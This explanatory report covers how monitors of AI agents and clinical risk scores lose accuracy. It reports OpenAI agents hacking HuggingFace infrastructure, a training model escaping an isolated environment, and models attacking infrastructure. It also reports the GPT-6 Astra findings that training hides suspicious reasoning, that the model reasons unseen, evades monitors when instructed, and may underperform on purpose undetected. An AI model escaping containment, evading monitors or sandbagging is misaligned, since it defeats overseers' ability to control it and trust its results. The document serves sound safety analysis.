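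OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after studying this breach and then tested it on the same breach, which resembles choosing a threshold on the cases used to test it. The test is therefore weaker evidence about the next incident, because agents that misbehave in a different way may be harder to recognise.

A replay of one disaster also contains no harmless runs, so it cannot measure false alarms. A monitor that paged someone about every agent would have passed the replay. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. With 20,000 agents and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per agent, responders would get 20 false pages from one round of testing. Frequent false alarms may make people slower to respond. Diario TI notes that OpenAI published no detection rates and that nobody outside the company has validated the replay.

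A recording also cannot show how people would have reacted. Suppose the monitors have a 95% chance of raising the alarm in time, responders have a 70% chance of pausing the test, and their repair has an 80% chance of holding when the test resumes. The chance of preventing the breach is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 53%. The replay supports only the first figure, and the other two steps failed on 27 June and 5 July.

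In September, a real incident tested part of the human response when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it improved their containment. This is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew the outcome beforehand. But it is a single success that the company chose to publish, and it happened in training, where alerts page staff around the clock.

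Outside testers have examined only the monitoring system as it was on 21 July, before its expansion. METR and Redwood Research looked for gaps in it and estimated that only 75% to 94% of the relevant internal agent activity was eligible for monitoring, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports. No monitor, however good, could have flagged the rest. METR has not checked OpenAI's repairs.

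### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI describes the breach as an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It argues that its customers have protections that these tests lacked. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its public products use, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs, and that weak escalation contributed. It has promised clearer rules about who must be told of such behaviour and who may stop or restart a test.

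The chain-of-thought monitors were not running in the three days before the breach, but in late June staff had looked, understood much of what they saw and let the test go on. The blogger thezvi's claim in July, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, that there was no oversight at all and that OpenAI simply had not looked is therefore fair for those three days but not for late June. After OpenAI published its report, the same blogger complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that it contained little reflection on decision making or safety culture. This criticism is stronger, because the report gives the agents' actions to the minute but has only one sentence on the advice of 27 June and does not explain the reasoning behind it.

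Other critics object that OpenAI controls what outsiders can learn. The US congressman Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that companies should have to report such incidents; reporting is now voluntary. Without such reports, outsiders cannot count how many similar warnings end harmlessly.

The first warning came from employees, so future warnings depend partly on whether staff feel safe raising them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety department. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that one of them, whose job included coordinating with METR, was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and the remaining employees may be equally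 unsure when deciding whether to report a similar warning sign.

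## What makes a proxy stop tracking the hazard?

OpenAI's replay showed that its new monitors could have detected the agents of July 2026, but not how long they will keep detecting later ones. A monitor can lose accuracy even if nobody alters it, because conditions may change, people may act on its alarms, somebody may start to optimise the proxy, or the monitored system may no longer be the one the monitor was built for. The loss is easy to miss when nobody can measure the hazard directly.

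### When conditions change

Each week, the US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients on their chance of dying or going into hospital within 90 days. Several of its offices treat the top tenth as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated past years' scores with the original formula and compared them with what happened to the patients.

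| Scores from | All patients who died or went into hospital | High-risk patients who did | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| December 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 8.8% |

A small rise in the false-alarm rate meant that about 18,000 more patients were wrongly flagged. The AUROC stayed stable, so anyone who watched only the AUROC would have missed the rise.

The share of correct alarms fell from 18.3% to 14.3% mostly because harm became less common. The score always flags a tenth of the patients, however many are in danger. If it had caught the same share of cases with the same false-alarm rate, the drop in harm from 3.8% to 3.0% would by itself have cut the share of correct alarms to about 15%. Kolla and colleagues found no significant decline before the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed how people used hospitals. Some patients who stayed at home in 2020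 may have been as ill as those whom hospitals admitted in 2016. If so, the recorded outcome had also become a worse measure of the danger.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives a clearer example of a learned relation that weakened. The study followed four unchanged systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. One of them predicted whether a hospital patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. The share of patients who did stayed at about 9%, but the system's AUROC fell from 0.82 before deployment to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that.

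Its predicted probabilities became inaccurate sooner. Kopanitsa measured this with the *calibration slope*, which is 1 if the real odds double whenever the predicted odds double. The slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months and then to 0.71. At 0.71, doubling the predicted odds raises the real odds by only about 64%, so a threshold chosen to match a certain risk no longer matches it. Changes in patient demographics explained little of the decline. It was associated with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the system calculated the score.

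The usual remedies are to recalibrate the monitor, which rescales its output, or to retrain it on newer data. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent changes and retraining for large, lasting ones. Rescaling would not have improved the veterans' flags, because it leaves the same patients in the top tenth. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports an average AUROC over a six-year simulation of 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.875 without retraining. Retraining every three months did no better, at 0.892.

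Some models hardly drift. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained a model on Scottish records up to May 2014. They found that it performed as well in 2017 as in 2015, provided it received up-to-date information about each patient. Other monitors may need only a new threshold, as the probes for repetition loops probably did on unfamiliar prompts.

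### When a warning prevents the harm

Part of the decline that Kopanitsa measured could mean that the warnings worked. Ward staff saw the scores, and if they treated the highest-risk patients early enough to keep them out of intensive care, those patients' predicted risks would look too high afterwards.

In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 machines show a warning sign. In the first year, nobody responds to it. In the second year, staff inspect every machine with the sign and prevent 95% of the failures.

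| | Machines | Failures if nobody responds | Failures if staff respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 20 (2%) |
| Without the sign | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 180 (2%) |

The sign is as informative in the second year as in the first, but the share of alarms that look false has risen from 60% to 98%. A model retrained on the second year's record predicts that machines with the sign are no more likely to fail than the others. If the operators install that model, the alarms stop and the 400 failures return. Retraining on the third year's record then brings the alarms back.

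Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show that repeated updating can cause this kind of oscillation. The score can also settle at a value that already includes the effect of staff responding to it. Suppose staff work harder on machines with higher scores, preventing 40% of failures when the score is 40%, 24% when it is 24%, and so on. Machines that would have failed 40% of the time then fail 24% of the time, and the retrained model displays 24%. Staff do less, and the failure rate rises to 30%. After a few more rounds the score settles at about 29%. That is an accurate forecast of the failure rate when staff respond to a score of 29%, but anyone who reads it as the risk of leaving the machine alone will underestimate the danger.

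The Scottish emergency-admission score is exposed to this problem. Family doctors could already look up an earlier version of the score while the records used to train the new one were being collected. Whenever a doctor used the old score to keep a patient out of hospital, the new model was trained on a patient who had the same warning signs but stayed well. Liley and colleagues list safely updating scores already in use as an open challenge, though they do not show that the effect was large in Scotland.

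Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves an artificial lung for patients with a chance above 10%, so these patients die without it, and the retrained model puts their chances at zero. The model looks accurate because the hospital followed it. Accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor helps. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that if a monitor gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk cases after deployment, this may indicate that using it did some good.

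The most direct remedy is to withhold some alarms at random and see what happens, but this is hard to justify when lives are at stake. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest giving the model to randomly chosen hospitals or wards and not to others. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the time they end.

Analysts can instead estimate how many harms the responses prevented and add them back. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction that amounts to

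true share of correct alarms = observed share + harms prevented ÷ alarms.

For the machines, this gives 2% + 380 ÷ 1,000 = 40%, the original figure. The correction worked well in Ansari and colleagues' simulations, but estimating the number of prevented harms requires separate evidence on how well the response works. Without a trial, analysts must assume that they have accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated cases, which they cannot confirm from the data.

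An easier option for operators of software agents may be to let a copy of a stopped run continue in a simulation. At least, they should record every intervention and label stopped runs separately from harmless ones in the training data.

### When the proxy becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, while discussing British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. People now usually state *Goodhart's law* more simply, as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

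David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four variants. Suppose a factory judges its pumps by temperature, because failing pumps run hot. In the *regressional* variant, managers who pick the pumps with the lowest readings also pick sensors that happen to read low. If sensor errors vary as much as the real temperatures do, the chosen pumps are on average only half as far below normal as they appear. In the *extremal* variant, a relation that holds in the usual range fails outside it, so the coldest pump may have stopped working. In the *causal* variant, people change the proxy without affecting the hazard, for example by pointing a fan at the casing while the bearing inside keeps wearing out. In the *adversarial* variant, someone with different aims exploits the measure. For example, a contractor paid for low readings might move the sensors to a cooler spot.

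Training can put the same kind of pressure on a neural network's behaviour. Researchers have found that penalising a language model for suspicious reasoning can remove that reasoning without removing the misbehaviour it revealed. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, which is easily mistaken for better behaviour.

The main remedy is to keep the proxy out of the training objective. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, write that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on its models' chains of thought for this reason. Weaker pressure is harder to avoid. Engineers who keep revising a model until the monitor stops raising alerts are selecting for an absence of alerts, whether they have fixed the behaviour or only removed the sign that the monitor detects. They can guard against this by keeping a second proxy that nobody uses for training or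 for choosing between models.

### When the monitored system changes

A new version of an AI model may leave different traces from the old one, even if nobody has trained it to. OpenAI tracks this for written reasoning. Guan and colleagues call a model *monitorable* if a monitor can predict some property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task, from its reasoning or other records. Prediction can fail because the relevant information is missing or because the monitor cannot interpret it. In its basic form, their score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor that gets 90% of each scores 0.81 and one that flags everything scores zero.

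OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline appeared in ordinary tests, in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. Some of these tests add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell that the hint changed the answer. Astra's reasoning scored lower than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less of it and sometimes none. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, but it remained in a test of destructive actions and in one of two tests with health questions.

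The results also depended on what the monitor could read. A monitor that had access to only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI attributes some of that gain to quirks of the tests. A monitor with access to everything generally did worse.

Another test measures whether a model can control the form of its reasoning when asked, for instance by writing only in lower-case letters. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran its own version and also found that Astra complied more often, at 93% against 48%. These figures measure the ability to shape reasoning on request, not whether the model uses that ability to conceal anything.

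The institute also tested how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing out its reasoning. It estimated that Astra succeeds half the time on problems with a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. This matters because a monitor cannot read reasoning that the model never writes. The estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training, and the institute did not test whether Astra avoids detection in practice.

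OpenAI did test that by instructing the model to avoid detection, and it sometimes succeeded. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. It also takes the trend seriously and is still investigating what it means for more capable models. However, OpenAI thinks it would probably be unable to reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming in a test. If so, good test results, including those behind the comparison with Sol, are weaker evidence than they look.

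A fall in the monitorability score can be a statistical artifact. Guan and colleagues describe one such fall, late in a training run, in a test of whether a model would give wrong answers on purpose. The model answers each question 30 times with a prompt that invites wrong answers and 30 times without it. If the prompt has no effect and the model gets a question wrong a fifth of the time either way, it might still, by chance, make eight mistakes with the prompt and five without. The test would then count an effect that does not exist and score the monitor as having missed it. As the model stopped responding to the prompt, such flukes made up more and more of the data.

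Guan and colleagues now use some of the answers to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, too few valid questions remained late in the run to report a score, and the apparent decline disappeared. OpenAI used the corrected method for Astra, so this error is unlikely to explain the decline there.

When a system changes, the remedy is to repeat the measurements on each new version before relying on the old monitor. The measurements for Astra support using monitors that read actions as well as reasoning. In a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems, a sensitive monitor that read both caught almost all of the sabotage that the company had told the model to carry out.

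### How to notice a failure without measuring the hazard

Some warning signs can be detected before outcomes are known. In Kopanitsa's study, outcomes took between a day and two months to arrive, while missing inputs and delays were visible as soon as the system made a prediction. Such signs show that something has changed, but not whether the monitor performs worse as a result.

A second proxy can help if it depends on the hazard in a different way. For a pump, engineers might measure both temperature and metal particles in the oil. If each proxy misses 10% of failures and the misses are independent, only 1% of failures escape both, but if both proxies depend on the same sign, they may miss the same 10%. For example, a sepsis score that rises when doctors order antibiotics adds little to the doctors' own suspicion. When two proxies that used to agree diverge, at least one of them has probably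 changed its relation to the hazard, and the people monitoring them should find out which.

Engineers can also plant known faults and count how many the monitor catches, as OpenAI did with the instructed sabotage. If the monitor catches 59 out of 59 independent faults, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of faults of that kind. The same arithmetic requires 59 harmless cases to certify a 5% false-alarm budget. Repeating the test each month would reveal a decline in the share of faults caught. But engineers can plant only the faults they have thought of, and an AI model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

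Random audits can find failures that nobody thought of. Suppose a monitor leaves 20,000 runs unflagged, and reviewers examine 1,000 of them in depth, the same 5% share that OpenAI samples. If they find two harmful runs, the best estimate is that the monitor missed

2 × 20,000 ÷ 1,000 = 40 harmful runs.

With only two harmful runs found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 140. If the reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful runs they read, the best estimate rises from 40 to 50.

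If reviewers find no missed harmful runs in a sample of 1,000, the monitor could still have missed up to about 60 harmful runs out of 20,000, at 95% confidence. Each missed run has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, so if there are M of them, the chance that the reviewers see none is 0.95ᴹ, which falls to 5% when M is about 58. A common shortcut, dividing three by the sample size and multiplying by the total number of runs, gives almost the same answer: 3 ÷ 1,000 × 20,000 = 60. To lower the limit on missed runs to about six, reviewers would have to read nearly 8,000 runs.

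Small audits are also slow to reveal a decline. If reviewers find two harmful runs one month and eight the next, the monitor may have become four times worse, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time even if nothing had changed. Pooling several months of audits gives a more reliable answer but takes longer. Reviewers can also sample more heavily where they expect misses, such as just below the threshold, as long as they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

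Unlike a count of false alarms, an audit of unflagged cases isn't distorted by successful prevention. In the example of the machines, the failure rate among those without the sign was 2% whether or not staff responded to the alarms. Ansari and colleagues prove that this holds in general, provided the monitor affects people's actions only through its alarms. The audit does require a reviewer who can recognise the harm on close inspection, and even a review of all 20,000 runs will miss a harmful disposition that has not yet shown itself in any of them.
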